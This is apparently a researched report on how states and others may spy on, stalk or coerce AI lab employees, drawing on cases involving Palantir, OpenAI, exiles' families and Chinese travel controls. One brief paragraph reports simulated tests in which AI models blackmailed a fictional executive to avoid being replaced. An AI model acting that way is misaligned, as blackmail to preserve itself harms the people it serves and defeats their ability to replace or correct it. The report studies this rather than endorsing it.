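Part of the alleged work was espionage that required no cooperation from employees, willing or forced. D'iu photographed employees' laptop screens at cafés near Palantir's offices in Palo Alto, California. He also carried a laptop and Wi-Fi equipment that his handlers could control remotely to collect data from nearby employees. The court filings do not state whether they obtained any.

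The rest of the work concerned the employees. The handlers sent D'iu what investigators call "target packages" on particular employees, including one executive. According to Martin, these contained home addresses, relatives, career histories and assessments of each person's "strengths and weaknesses". D'iu's tasks included posing as a food delivery driver and knocking on employees' doors to check who lived there. All four addresses in the handlers' messages belonged to employees.

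Meduza's *U.S. charges 25-year-old Russian with spying on Palantir employees* (2026) reports that a search turned up a notebook with employees' home addresses and details about them and their families. h.ua's *США висунули чотири обвинувачення росіянину Ігорю Д’ю у шпигунстві проти Palantir* (2026), a brief Ukrainian summary, reports ten addresses in the notebook, at least five of them employees' homes, and dossiers on at least three people. If those figures are right, the operation had gathered information on a handful of employees at a large company.

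The police learned of it through an employee whom D'iu followed as she drove from the company's Palo Alto office toward San Francisco. Inquisitr's *Federal grand jury indicts Igor D'iu on Russia agent and stalking charges* (2026) dates the incident to about 3 September. He stayed behind her for nearly 30 miles, making illegal turns and running a red light as she tried to get away. She called 911 and found a police patrol car near San Francisco. A police report described her as emotionally distressed.

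Police traced the car to D'iu, who had rented it with a driving license. He told them he had followed the woman because he wanted to ask her on a date. Palantir then gave investigators security footage that showed the same car outside its office on earlier days, and possibly two other attempts to follow employees, which would have cast doubt on his explanation.

On his handlers' orders, D'iu changed cars, bought a new SIM card and left California, but he returned several weeks later. The FBI intercepted forged identity documents sent to him. Inquisitr dates the arrest to 30 October, eight weeks after the pursuit. Meduza puts the maximum sentence at 21 years.

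### What the dossiers could have been for

The public account includes no claim that anyone forced an employee to cooperate. Officials describe the operation differently. M. Scott Proctor of the Justice Department's national security division called the alleged conduct an attempt at intimidation. Craig Missakian, the US Attorney for Northern California, described an operation to "target and harass" employees, and the FBI's Roman Rozhavsky described stalking to gather intelligence.

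The federal stalking law covers surveillance only when the person intends to kill, injure, harass or intimidate somebody, so the stalking charge suggests that prosecutors think they can prove such intent. Secretly watching people for information would not be enough. Prosecutors have not charged D'iu with extortion.

A list of relatives and weaknesses would be useful to someone planning coercion, but equally useful to a recruiter looking for an employee with debts or a hacker trying to write a convincing email. The visits to homes make a hacker somewhat less likely, since a hacker has no need to know who answers the door. Someone who planned to come back would need to know, but may have intended to threaten, frighten, injure or only keep watching.

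Some of the evidence also doesn't fit intimidation well. Intimidation works only if the target notices it, and a man dressed as a delivery driver is trying not to be noticed. The pursuit frightened the woman, but it may have been clumsy surveillance rather than a show of force. The explanation about Ukraine doesn't settle the matter either, because D'iu heard it from his handlers. The FBI said the case fits Russian intelligence services' growing use of criminals and other "disposable agents", and handlers have little reason to tell such agents the real plan.

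The Palantir case is best described as ordinary spying combined with preparation that could serve coercion. At least one episode terrified an employee, whatever its aim. The case resembles the filming of the Belgian nuclear official's home in 2015, whose purpose is also unknown, but the Palantir evidence is more specific because the handlers allegedly wrote down each person's weaknesses and sent someone to an employee's door.

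The case is weak evidence of how often this happens. Investigators traced D'iu partly through accounts in his own name, which showed searches for the company, for employees' addresses and for ways around border checkpoints. A more careful agent would have left less evidence and might never have been identified. The case is also only partly about AI. The alleged reason for choosing Palantir was its help to Ukraine, and that reason would apply to an AI lab only if a military at war relied on the lab's models. A foreign state would have a different reason to study a lab's employees, namely their access to weights and algorithmic secrets.

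The employee's call seems to have mattered more than any other safeguard. She realized that the car was following her, looked for the police and reported it at once, which started the investigation. If the footage does show two earlier attempts to follow people, neither led to an investigation, perhaps because nobody noticed them. MITRE's experiment with suspicious messages suggests that employers cannot count on staff to make such reports.

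An employer can make small reports more useful by collecting them in one place. A delivery driver at the wrong door means nothing to the person who answers it, but if four employees mention one in the same month, the security team has good reason to look for a pattern. For this to work, staff have to know that the company wants to hear about odd events at home as well as at the office, and the company has to avoid making them feel foolish for reporting them.

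### The hidden recorder at OpenAI

A month before the indictment of D'iu, prosecutors accused an OpenAI engineer of secretly planting a recording device in a company conference room and charged him with intercepting or trying to intercept spoken communications. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026), an Associated Press report that draws on the criminal complaint, says OpenAI found the device behind a television on 30 September. The FBI arrested the engineer on 9 October and was still investigating when he first appeared in court four days later.

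The room had no camera when the device was placed there. Cameras elsewhere in the offices showed the engineer near the room about half a dozen times in September, although he was not authorized to enter it. OpenAI then put a camera in the room, and according to the FBI it recorded him coming in and checking behind the television. The complaint also says that he had repeatedly asked about the company's buildings, meeting rooms and calendars, and that he left a bag in another room with his identification and a second recorder inside.

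OpenAI fired him. It said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data.

Officials said he aimed to record sensitive conversations about the company's technology, but the complaint does not explain what he might have wanted to do with the recordings. He is a Saudi national, but the ABC News report mentions no link to any government, and nationality alone is not evidence of motive. No source suggests that anyone threatened him. On the public facts, the case is an alleged attempt to spy on an employer, and it is relevant to coercion only because a coerced engineer might have done the same things.

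The OpenAI bugging case shows why algorithmic secrets are hard to protect. A recorder in a meeting room can capture whatever researchers explain aloud, and restrictions on copying weights would not have stopped it. *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) reports that researchers see the episode as a reason for tighter controls on employees' access to sensitive information. That seems right but incomplete. The engineer allegedly entered a room that was already closed to him, so the company also needed a way to detect that he had entered.

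The evidence in the investigation consisted of movements, searches and objects, and it would have looked the same whether the person acted for money, for a government or out of fear for a relative. An employer should decide in advance how to respond when the motive is unclear. It can stop the employee's access immediately and still ask whether somebody is threatening the employee before it decides what kind of case it has. Asking has little downside. If somebody is, the police may need to find a hostage or an extortionist, and the suspect is their best witness.

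### Threats meant to stop AI work

Other people have threatened AI staff because they want AI development to stop. In November 2025 OpenAI told employees in San Francisco to stay inside its offices after receiving information that a man formerly associated with the protest group Stop AI wanted to harm its staff. The group said it was committed to nonviolence. In April 2026 somebody threw a firebomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Nobody was hurt. Police arrested a man who had allegedly gone on to threaten to burn down OpenAI's headquarters. Prosecutors said he was carrying a document that argued against AI and listed names and addresses of AI executives and investors.

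The firebomb was attempted violence and the other incident was intimidation, but neither involved a demand for access. Both are well-known cases, so they don't show how common such incidents are. Home security, a quick way to warn staff, and keeping private addresses out of public view where possible help protect employees from these threats, while tighter control over a lab's weights does not.

The two kinds of threat overlap in their early stages. A firebomber and a foreign intelligence service can both use a list of names and home addresses, and a security team that finds somebody compiling one usually won't know which kind of threat it is. An opponent of AI could also try to use threats to force an engineer to commit sabotage, such as deleting a model or disabling a system. An engineer who gave in would be a coerced insider, even without stealing anything.

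Labs appear to treat all of this as one job. The American Prospect describes an Anthropic advertisement for an "enterprise intelligence specialist", at $180,000 to $230,000 a year, who would investigate threats and help employees stay ahead of them. The subjects include terrorism, crime, activism and the targeting of the AI sector by states. Having one team makes sense because the early signs look alike. Including activism is more awkward because most protest against AI companies is lawful speech. A team that watches protesters the way it watches spies will spend much of its time on people who threaten nobody, and it may lose the trust of employees who agree with some of the protesters.

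In simulated tests that Anthropic published in 2025, AI models from several developers acted as an email assistant at a fictional company. To avoid being replaced, some blackmailed a fictional executive by threatening to reveal the executive's affair.

### What Anthropic told investors

Companies that sell shares to the public in the United States must describe the risks to their business, and Anthropic did so in the prospectus in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that an amended version of the filing warns that state-backed actors and competitors could pressure staff after they join the company.

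A warning like this is limited evidence, because investors can sue over a serious risk that a company leaves out, so companies tend to list every risk they can think of. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, counts about 94 pages of risks in a filing of roughly 300. The sentence about pressure on staff shows that Anthropic and its lawyers considered the possibility real enough to mention, but it does not say that anyone has applied such pressure.

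Constantin quotes Anthropic as writing that "we have been and expect that we will continue to be targeted" by job applicants using false identities. This statement describes something that has already happened, whereas the warning about pressure on employees, in Constantin's paraphrase, concerns something that could happen. A thorough check of documents and references may expose an applicant's hidden purpose, but it cannot reveal pressure that begins after hiring.

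"Pressure" may also mean something short of coercion, such as a competitor offering an engineer money or a promotion to bring documents along to a new job. The warning is therefore a reason to plan for coerced insiders, but it does not add to the number of known cases.

### Security hiring and new office rules

Companies' spending may be better evidence of what worries them than their legal warnings. A November 2026 *Financial Times* investigation, summarized by Constantin, found that OpenAI had hired from the CIA and that Anthropic had recruited from US intelligence agencies for "internal risk" roles that watch its own staff. In August 2025, OpenAI made Aristedes Mahairas, who had spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, its head of corporate security. Anthropic set up a national security advisory council the same year, with members including David Cohen, twice a deputy director of the CIA.

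*The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) reports that Anthropic had hired 33 people for counterintelligence by mid-November 2026, compared with 14 in 2025 and nine in 2024. Counterintelligence means finding and stopping other people's spying. Hiring more than doubled in a year, though the numbers are still small. Anthropic was also growing quickly, so these figures alone do not show that security took up a larger share of its staff.

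AI companies may also be hiring former intelligence officers to win government contracts. Intelligence Online's *Ruée du secteur de l'IA vers les anciens du renseignement* (2026) connects the rush to hire them with the companies' interest in working for the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, at a time when the companies' market values looked vulnerable. A former CIA officer can both help to win such contracts and guard against espionage. Roles that monitor a company's own staff fit the security explanation better, because they do little to bring in customers.

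OpenAI has also put up turnstiles and "tented spaces" to wall off parts of its buildings, and it keeps private and public meeting rooms in separate areas with different access rules. Meta's Superintelligence Lab has a building in Menlo Park that other staff cannot enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit.

These barriers would help somewhat against coercion, whether or not the companies intended this. An employee who cannot enter a room or hear what people say in it has less to give to anyone who threatens them. Outsiders who know this also have less reason to target that employee. However, the barriers hinder research, because engineers can't help solve colleagues' problems that they don't overhear. They also concentrate the risk, because an adversary who learns who may enter the closed building has a shorter list of people to threaten.

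The effect of the internal-risk teams is harder to predict. They may well notice a coerced employee's unusual behavior, but a frightened engineer may hesitate to call them if staff know them mainly for investigating colleagues. Former intelligence officers may be good at helping someone in that position because they have worked with people under pressure, provided their employer asks them to protect staff as well as monitor them.

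These office measures protect employees only on company property. The woman who escaped from D'iu was on the road, and the other employees he allegedly looked for were at home. A company can extend some protection to a house in California, but it can do much less for an employee's parents in another country, where a hostile government could find them without smuggling anyone across a border.

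## How states press researchers through relatives abroad

Police in Tehran or Shanghai who want something from an engineer in California can pressure the engineer's parents, a tactic called coercion by proxy. It has been documented many times against dissidents and journalists but rarely against engineers and scientists.

### How the pressure reaches someone abroad

In November 2014 a Uyghur factory worker in the Netherlands got a phone call from his brother in Xinjiang, the region of western China where most Uyghurs live. Chinese police had obtained the worker's number from his relatives and forced the brother to call. They then took over the call and threatened to take the brother unless the worker provided information on other Uyghurs in the Netherlands. *At Home and Abroad* (Adamson and Tsourapas, 2020) cites the case from Amnesty International interviews.

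The case follows the usual four steps. Officials identify a relative, they contact or punish that relative, word reaches the person abroad, and a demand follows. Here one phone call covered the last three steps, but the order and the messenger vary between cases. Tajik police called the father of Humayra Bakhtiyar, a journalist in Europe, and told him he would lose his job as a schoolteacher unless he persuaded her to come home. The Egyptian activist Wael Ghonim received the demand first. The Egyptian embassy in Washington asked him to go silent or cooperate, he refused, and the authorities arrested his brother a few days later.

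A tiger kidnapping eventually ends, as the one in Belfast did after about a day, but a state can keep up the pressure for years because it does not have to hide or guard anyone. The relative still lives at home, where officials can visit again next month or in ten years, so it may never be safe for the employee to speak.

The demands can also start small. The police asked the worker in the Netherlands about his acquaintances. An official might similarly ask an engineer who works on which team. Answering may break the employer's rules, and the official could then also threaten to tell the employer.

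Police where the employee lives can do little about threats to a relative abroad. They can trace a car that follows someone from Palo Alto, but they have no powers in the relative's town, where the police may be the ones making the threat. If the relative is not a citizen of the employee's new country, that country's diplomats may not be able to help either.

One argument drawn from the espionage cases is that people under threat make poor long-term spies because they always have a reason to go to the authorities. Coercion by proxy weakens this argument, because employees have less reason to report a threat when the authorities can't rescue the hostage. A state that can keep threatening an employee's mother might keep a reluctant source for years, which is what an adversary seeking algorithmic secrets would want. The early American cases that Herbig links to relatives trapped in Eastern Europe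 fit this pattern.

### Definitions and the interview evidence

Adamson and Tsourapas define coercion by proxy as the actual or threatened use of physical or other sanctions against someone inside a state's territory to repress a target outside it. It is a form of transnational repression, which covers what states do to silence or control people beyond their borders. The sanctions range from murder and imprisonment to surveillance and limits on a relative's freedoms. Adamson and Tsourapas say the method has few drawbacks for the state, because it violates no other state's sovereignty and attracts little diplomatic attention.

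A state may punish relatives for something the target has already done, or threaten them to deter the target from doing something. North Korea, for example, has sent mostly married men with children to work in Qatar and kept their families at home as insurance against defection. A state may also threaten relatives to compel an action, as the police did with the Uyghur worker, and this is the use that turns an employee into a coerced insider. Together, these practices create a climate of control in which people censor themselves without any specific threat. The great majority of documented cases involve silencing critics, so they show that states have the means to threaten relatives but are weaker evidence of how often states do so to obtain technology.

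*Going after the family* (Moss, Michaelsen and Kennedy, 2022) is the most detailed study of the practice, which it calls "proxy punishment". It pools 246 interviews from three research projects on activists from Syria, Iran, Egypt and Libya living abroad. The interviews took place between 2011 and 2019 in countries that included Britain, the United States and Turkey. The sample is not statistically representative, and because it consists of activists, it is likely to miss people who gave in to a demand and never told anyone.

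The interviews describe five kinds of pressure on relatives:

- physical harm, arrest or interrogation
- threats and harassment by officials
- forced denunciations of the exile, often on television
- loss of jobs, property or official papers
- bans on travel.

Families often suffered several of these at once, and the exiles found it hard to predict what would come next. Some of the measures look like ordinary bureaucracy. One Egyptian activist's relatives could not get identity cards and so could not work legally. An employer who heard only that an engineer's brother was having trouble with paperwork would have no reason to suspect espionage.

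The exiles' responses depended on their commitment to the cause and their "social capital", meaning the status and organizations that could support them in their new country. People with little of either went silent, while those with plenty of both fought back in public. Most of the 246 were strongly committed but had weak support, and they looked for a middle way. Some worked anonymously, and others cut off contact with their families or pretended to. One Iranian editor was rude to his father on the phone so that the agents he assumed were listening would think his father had no influence over him.

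An engineer is likely to have less conviction to draw on than these activists had. Many of them believed they were fighting a dictatorship, and few people feel that strongly about an employer's training methods, so the employer's support would matter more. The BBC, for example, first wrote privately to Iranian officials on behalf of its Persian-language journalists. This had no effect, and in 2017 it complained formally to the United Nations. Iranian media organizations in exile also gave staff psychological help, and one editor said colleagues came to see that giving way would only invite more pressure.

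None of this reliably protected the relatives. When an Egyptian activist in Germany threatened to publicize the harassment of his family, the pressure eased for a while, but it increased again after he met European officials.

### What the counts leave out

Freedom House, an American non-profit that monitors political freedom, keeps the best-known database of transnational repression. Its latest report, *Collaboration and Resistance* (Gorokhovskaia and Vaughan, 2026), records 126 incidents in 2025 and 1,375 since 2014. At least 54 governments have tried to silence dissidents abroad in that time. More than half of the 2025 incidents took place in Southeast Asia and East Africa, and 97 were detentions or unlawful deportations.

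These numbers cover only direct, physical acts against the person abroad. Freedom House said in an earlier report that it did not systematically track coercion by proxy, so the phone call to the Netherlands would not appear in the total. It has also described coercion by proxy as much more widespread than the physical attacks. This is a judgment rather than a count, but it is plausible because coercion by proxy takes little effort.

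Even the count of physical incidents is incomplete. It comes from news reports, civil society groups and other public sources, and Freedom House's *Authoritarian Collaboration Fueled Transnational Repression in 2025* says these are likely only a small fraction of the cases that occur. Freedom House also revises its totals. It had counted 1,219 incidents for 2014–2024, and adding the 126 from 2025 gives 1,345. The current total is 1,375, so the researchers must have added 30 older incidents later.

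China was responsible for 272 of those 1,219 incidents, or 22 percent, more than any other state. That is a reason to take China's methods seriously, but the database is about dissidents, not engineers. The share also doesn't show how likely the Chinese government is to threaten any given emigrant, because China has a very large population abroad and attracts a lot of scrutiny.

### Iran, Russia and Saudi Arabia

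The BBC had unusually good evidence for its complaint. In a 2017 internal survey, 85 journalists at BBC Persian, more than half the staff, said that the Iranian authorities had interrogated their relatives because of their work. Moss and colleagues also describe how the authorities held a journalist's sister in solitary confinement for 17 days and used this to force the journalist into an interrogation over Skype. The BBC case is the closest of these to an AI lab, because the state targeted a whole workplace through the families of its staff. Most of the known demands were to stop work, though Moss and colleagues also found that officials pressured some exiles' relatives to spy on them during visits.

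Russian police arrested Yuri Zhdanov, a retired local official in his sixties, in March 2021. His son Ivan, who had left the country, ran opposition leader Alexei Navalny's Anti-Corruption Foundation. The charge concerned the allocation of a municipal flat. A court gave the father a suspended sentence that December, and in 2022 another ruling sent him to prison. Ivan Zhdanov called the case retaliation for his work. States that control the courts can usually present such cases as ordinary crimes, and the Russian authorities presented this one as abuse of office.

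Saad Aljabri, a former senior Saudi intelligence official, moved to Canada after falling out of favor. Saudi authorities stopped two of his children, Omar and Sarah, from leaving the country in 2017 and detained them in March 2020, when they were 21 and 20. A court then sentenced Omar to nine years in prison and Sarah to six and a half for money laundering and trying to flee. Aljabri says the government was using them to force him to return. Saudi Arabia accuses him of stealing billions of dollars, which he denies.

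Aljabri interests a state mainly because of what he knows, so he resembles a senior AI researcher more than most exiles do. His case also shows that such pressure can last for years, since almost three passed between the travel ban and the arrests.

### Exit bans and Operation Fox Hunt

An exit ban forbids a person to leave a country. China uses exit bans in criminal investigations and civil disputes, and sometimes to put pressure on a relative of the banned person. In June 2018 Victor and Cynthia Liu, American siblings, flew to China with their mother. The police detained her and stopped the siblings from leaving, despite their US passports. Their father, Liu Changming, was a former state bank executive wanted in a large fraud case. The siblings said that the authorities were holding them to make him return, and that they had no contact with him. China let them leave in September 2021.

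China began Operation Fox Hunt in 2014 to bring back people it accuses of corruption and other economic crimes. Some of them may well be guilty. The US objects to agents who operate on American soil without telling the US government and who press people to return by frightening them or their families instead of going through legal channels.

The best-documented prosecution concerned Xu Jin, a former official from the city of Wuhan who was living in New Jersey with his wife. In April 2017 Chinese officials had Xu's 82-year-old father brought to the United States to tell his son to come home. The visit also let the group find Xu's home by having Michael McMahon, a retired New York police sergeant working as a private investigator, follow the father. In September 2018 two men left a note at the house saying that if Xu went back and served ten years in prison, his wife and children "will be all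 right".

In June 2023, a Brooklyn jury convicted McMahon and two other men of crimes that included stalking. It also convicted McMahon and one of the others of acting as illegal agents of China. McMahon said he had thought he was tracing assets for a private company. In 2025, a judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison, and President Trump pardoned him that November. China's foreign ministry has called the American accusations a smear and says its officers respect other countries' laws.

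The prosecutors could bring McMahon to trial because he worked in New Jersey. They also charged officials in China, who remain out of reach. If those officials had done no more than visit the father at home in Wuhan, an American court might have had nobody to try.

### What the National Intelligence Law requires

China's 2017 National Intelligence Law often comes up in discussions of Chinese employees at American companies. Article 7 requires all organizations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with national intelligence work in accordance with law, and to keep its secrets. Article 14 allows the intelligence agencies to request that help. Anyone who obstructs their work can be detained for up to 15 days, or prosecuted if the obstruction amounts to a crime. The law also requires intelligence work to respect human rights and protect the lawful interests of individuals.

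The duty falls on Chinese citizens and organizations, not on people of Chinese descent in general. An engineer who has become an American citizen is no longer a Chinese citizen under Chinese law, which does not recognize dual nationality. The law lets agencies operate both inside and outside China, but it does not say clearly whether a Chinese citizen living abroad, such as in San Francisco, has to comply with a request.

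Scholars read the law differently. Murray Scot Tanner, a specialist in Chinese security, argued soon after it passed that it shifted the country's security law from defense to offense by creating duties to help with intelligence gathering. Jeremy Daum, a legal scholar who runs the translation site China Law Translate, argues that the text is narrower than its critics think. He also thinks the dispute matters less than they suppose, since the law is a poor guide to what the state can make people do. Donald Clarke, an American professor of Chinese law, made a related point about the telecommunications company Huawei. Its lawyers had argued that Chinese law did not oblige it to help spies abroad, and Clarke replied that such legal limits do not in practice constrain the Chinese government.

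Clarke's point seems right for coercion. An official who can threaten a father's job does not need Article 7, and repealing it would not make the father safer. The law may still help the official, who can present the demand as a civic duty, and it may make refusing feel riskier. The law is not evidence that any particular employee has received a request.

### Engineers and scientists in the court record

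William Sebold, a German-born American who had worked in aircraft plants, is a clear case of a technical worker coerced through family. When he visited his mother in Germany in 1939, German intelligence officers asked him to spy on American military technology. According to the FBI, he agreed because he feared reprisals against his relatives there. He then went to the American consulate in Cologne, ostensibly about a missing passport, and told the staff what had happened. Back in New York, he worked for the FBI while pretending to work for Germany. The operation led to the conviction of 33 people.

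Sebold could report the threat secretly because he had an ordinary reason to visit the consulate. Without one, he might well have gone home and spied.

Modern prosecutions of technology workers mostly describe motives other than protecting relatives. Ahmad Abouammo, a manager at Twitter, took a luxury watch and at least $300,000 from a Saudi contact for information about users, and a jury convicted him in 2022. Prosecutors also charged Ali Alzabarah, a Saudi engineer at the company who had left for Saudi Arabia, with looking up thousands of accounts for the Saudi government. The charges describe rewards rather than threats. Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, copied confidential files about the company's AI chips and supercomputers while setting up his own company in China. A jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026. Nothing in the case suggested he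 was acting to protect a relative.

Court records are a poor source of evidence on coercion because some coerced engineers may appear in them as ordinary thieves. In American law, duress generally requires an immediate threat of death or serious injury and no reasonable chance to escape it or seek help. A threat to cut off the pension of an engineer's mother doesn't meet that standard, and neither does a threat the engineer had months to report to the FBI. The defense lawyer therefore has little reason to raise the threat before a jury, and the engineer has a strong reason to keep quiet about it while the mother still lives in the country that made it.

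American officials have made broader claims. Adamson and Tsourapas quote Senator Mark Warner, then vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, as saying in 2019 that Chinese spy services were telling families they would be in jeopardy if a son or daughter did not come back from the United States with intellectual property. Warner had access to classified material and may be right, but he gave no case that outsiders could check.

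### Gladstone AI and the Stanford Review

Gladstone AI, a small American company run by the brothers Jeremie and Edouard Harris, advises the US government on AI risks. Its 2024 action plan, which the State Department commissioned, drew on conversations with more than 200 people and described security at leading labs as inadequate. Its 2025 report, *America's Superintelligence Project*, argued that labs employ many Chinese nationals whom Beijing could pressure through their families.

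That argument is sound as far as it goes, since labs do employ researchers with relatives abroad and states do press people through their families. But Gladstone relied heavily on unnamed sources and did not identify any lab employee whom a state had coerced. In a 2025 podcast interview, the brothers also told a second-hand story about Chinese students at Berkeley who panicked during a power cut because they could not check in on time and feared for their families. The story could be true, but it is weak evidence.

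In May 2025 the *Stanford Review*, a conservative student newspaper, published Garret Molloy and Elsa Johnson's investigation of Chinese espionage at Stanford University. They interviewed faculty, students and China experts, most of whom asked for anonymity, and concluded that the Chinese Communist Party was running a broad intelligence-gathering campaign there. Some interviewees said Chinese students had handlers and faced pressure to share what they learned.

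The best-supported part of the article is about a man using the name Charles Chen, who contacted a student who worked on China, encouraged her to visit the country and tried to move the conversation to a Chinese messaging app. The reporters established that he had no affiliation with Stanford and had approached other students. He tried to cultivate her by being friendly rather than pressuring her, which fits the recruitment methods that Herbig describes. The article's account of pressure on Chinese students themselves relies on anonymous testimony.

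Anonymity is reasonable here, since police might visit the parents of a student who was named. But it also means that nobody outside the newspaper can tell how many students the accounts describe. Critics said the evidence was too thin for such a broad conclusion and that the article cast suspicion on every Chinese student on campus. Stanford said it was looking into the report and had contacted federal law enforcement. The Chinese government routinely rejects such allegations as fabrications.

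Written contracts provide firmer evidence of leverage over students. The China Scholarship Council, a state body that pays for many Chinese students to study abroad, requires guarantors in China, often relatives, who become liable if the student breaks the agreement. European newspapers published the terms of such contracts in 2023. The guarantee is meant to ensure that students return home and follow the rules, which is far from ordering them to steal, but it often gives the state a legal claim against a named relative before the student leaves China.

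### What the lack of a public case means

None of the cases described here involves an AI lab employee whom a state coerced through relatives, and neither Gladstone nor the *Stanford Review* identifies one. An obscure court file or classified records may contain such a case, but the public argument that this is happening at AI labs relies on analogy and unnamed sources.

The absence of public cases proves less if such cases rarely become public. Suppose, for illustration, that 500 lab employees have close relatives in states that use this method, and that those states press 1 percent of them, or five people, each year. If one case in ten becomes public, we should expect 1.5 public cases in three years, with a 22 percent chance of seeing none. Seeing none would then be only weak evidence against a problem of that size.

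If the states pressed 10 percent of these employees each year, we should expect 15 public cases in three years, and it would be almost impossible to see none. But if only one case in a hundred became public, the same rate would produce just 1.5 expected cases, and seeing none would be unsurprising. Nobody knows the real disclosure rate, but it is probably low because the employee, the employer and the state all have reasons to say nothing.

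The lack of cases therefore counts against claims that coercion of lab staff is routine and conspicuous. A handful of people could still be under pressure at any one time, and one with access to a lab's most valuable secrets could do serious damage.

### Travel limits on Chinese AI researchers

The Chinese state's treatment of AI researchers at home is evidence of how much it values them. Early in 2025 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid traveling to the United States. Officials worried that the travelers might reveal confidential information, or that the US might detain them as a bargaining chip. Soon afterwards the technology publication *The Information* reported that some staff at DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI developer, had to hand in their passports.

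The controls spread to private firms in 2026. Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) reported in May that people doing advanced AI work at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval to go abroad. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* (2026) adds that companies were asking top researchers to surrender their passports. Gulf News' *China imposes travel limits on AI workers at private firms* (2026) reported that officials chose people for their strategic value rather than their rank or employer, so the state has evidently tried to identify who holds important knowledge.

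In September, China extended its travel controls to the spouses and children of people whose work it considers vital to its security, according to The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026). InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026) reports that these relatives need permission even for short trips and that the government plans to add more people over time. 黃 (2026) points out in *怕都跑去美國？* that the measure is not a complete ban and that it is unclear whether it covers the families of all the restricted researchers. Executives of state companies and scientists in sensitive fields have faced similar limits for years.

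All of these 2026 accounts repeat Bloomberg's reporting, which relied on unnamed sources, so the number of outlets adds little confidence. However, a regulation that took effect on 15 September 2026 is public. According to ABC News, Chinese citizens who commit crimes overseas that endanger national security can be barred from leaving China for six months to three years after they return. Citizens who break technology export or import rules can also face an exit ban if the breach endangers industrial or technological security. China's internet regulator said the measures target illegal activity, not ordinary travelers.

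The simplest explanation for these controls is that China fears losing its researchers and their knowledge, especially since Meta tried to buy Manus, an AI company with Chinese roots, for about $2 billion and Beijing blocked the deal. American labs have the same fear, though they cannot take away a passport. A traveler is more likely to return if a spouse or child has to stay behind, and the controls show that the state considers family when it tries to control a researcher. But limits on people inside China are not evidence that the state threatens engineers in California.

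The new rules make it harder for a Chinese citizen at an American lab to judge whether a visit home is safe. The published descriptions do not list working for a foreign AI company as grounds for an exit ban, but the engineer cannot know how an official will interpret "technological security". An engineer who misjudges the risk would be within the state's direct reach, as their relatives already are. Some may stay away and depend on phone calls, which the police can listen to.

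The controls may also increase the number of people in this position. Bloomberg's report, as InternetUA summarizes it, suggests that ambitious specialists may have to choose between staying in China and leaving early in their careers, before they are important enough for the state to restrict. Most who leave will still have parents in China.

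## Screening staff by nationality or family ties

Some American politicians want to keep Chinese nationals away from sensitive technology because many Chinese AI researchers in the United States have parents in China. Screening by nationality is based on a person's citizenship, while screening by family ties is based on where their relatives live. An American citizen with parents in Shanghai passes a nationality check but may fail a family one, and the reverse is true of a Chinese citizen whose whole family has moved to California.

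In April 2026, Senators Chuck Grassley and Jim Banks asked nine companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, how many Chinese nationals they employed and how many of them had access to model weights, according to Axios' *Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards* (2026). Banks's office said the letter listed "coercive tactics" among China's methods. But a count of Chinese nationals leaves out naturalized Americans, and Chinese police can visit their relatives in China just as easily.

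### The argument for screening

The argument for screening staff by nationality or family ties is that a state can coerce an engineer by threatening to arrest relatives within its borders, leverage it lacks over someone whose family lives in the United States. In January 2026, several senators used this reasoning to urge a ban on Chinese citizens at US national laboratories, where about 3,200 Chinese nationals had received access in the 2024 fiscal year. LatestLY's *US Senators Urge Ban on Chinese Citizens at National Labs* reports their view that even proper vetting is insufficient because of Chinese law and China's intimidation of people overseas. The senators also complained that the number of cases can overwhelm the Energy Department's counterintelligence screeners, according to The Washington Times (2026).

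States do pressure people through their relatives, as the cases from Iran, Russia and China show. The best argument against screening for this is that a great many people are exposed to such pressure, while there is little public evidence that states use it on engineers. The pressure also depends on a person's relatives, not their nationality, so it is a poor reason to screen by nationality.

The case for screening also assumes that an employer can foresee which employees are exposed to coercion. This is the strongest part of the case, because coerced insiders show few other warning signs and employees can easily write a parent's address on a form. But the form shows only which employees a state could threaten, and very few of them may ever hear from an official. It also reveals little about how close a family is, and it goes out of date when an employee marries.

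Finally, supporters argue that a state gains little by threatening an employee who has no access to anything valuable. This argument holds fairly well for model weights but poorly for algorithmic secrets, which a dismissed engineer may take to a competitor. The state can also target someone else, for instance by bribing a colleague with no foreign ties. Limiting access removes the reward for threatening any employee, so the argument supports tighter access for everyone at least as well as it supports screening.

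### How security clearances treat foreign relatives

The US government has long examined the foreign relatives of people who want access to classified information. Officials apply 13 guidelines, in a version that took effect in 2017. Guideline B covers foreign influence, and because clearances normally go only to US citizens, it mainly affects Americans with relatives, friends or property abroad.

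Relatives abroad do not disqualify anyone automatically. Contact with a foreign relative raises a concern if it creates a "heightened risk" of exploitation, pressure or coercion. Other conditions include:

- ties that could make a person want to help a foreign country or person by passing on protected information
- sharing a home with someone whose connections create a heightened risk
- large financial interests abroad
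- failing to report foreign contacts when the rules require it.

Officials also consider whether the country is known for targeting Americans to obtain secrets.

The applicant can then present mitigating facts. The relative's position and country may make a conflict unlikely, or the contact may be casual and rare. The applicant may have such deep ties to the United States that officials can expect them to put US interests first. Prompt reporting of contacts, requests or threats also counts in the applicant's favor. Officials resolve any remaining doubt against the applicant, so a person can lose a clearance without having done anything wrong.

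Employees of defense contractors can ask for a hearing and then take the case to an appeal board. In a 2006 decision, ISCR Case No. 05-03846, the board said that a good security record normally counts for little when someone has relatives abroad, because having followed the rules in the past does not show how a person would react to a threat against a relative. It made an exception for people who followed the rules in dangerous conditions while making a significant contribution to national security. Such a record makes it more believable that the person would recognize, resist and report an attempt at coercion. Judges have since applied this exception to interpreters who served with American troops in Iraq and Afghanistan.

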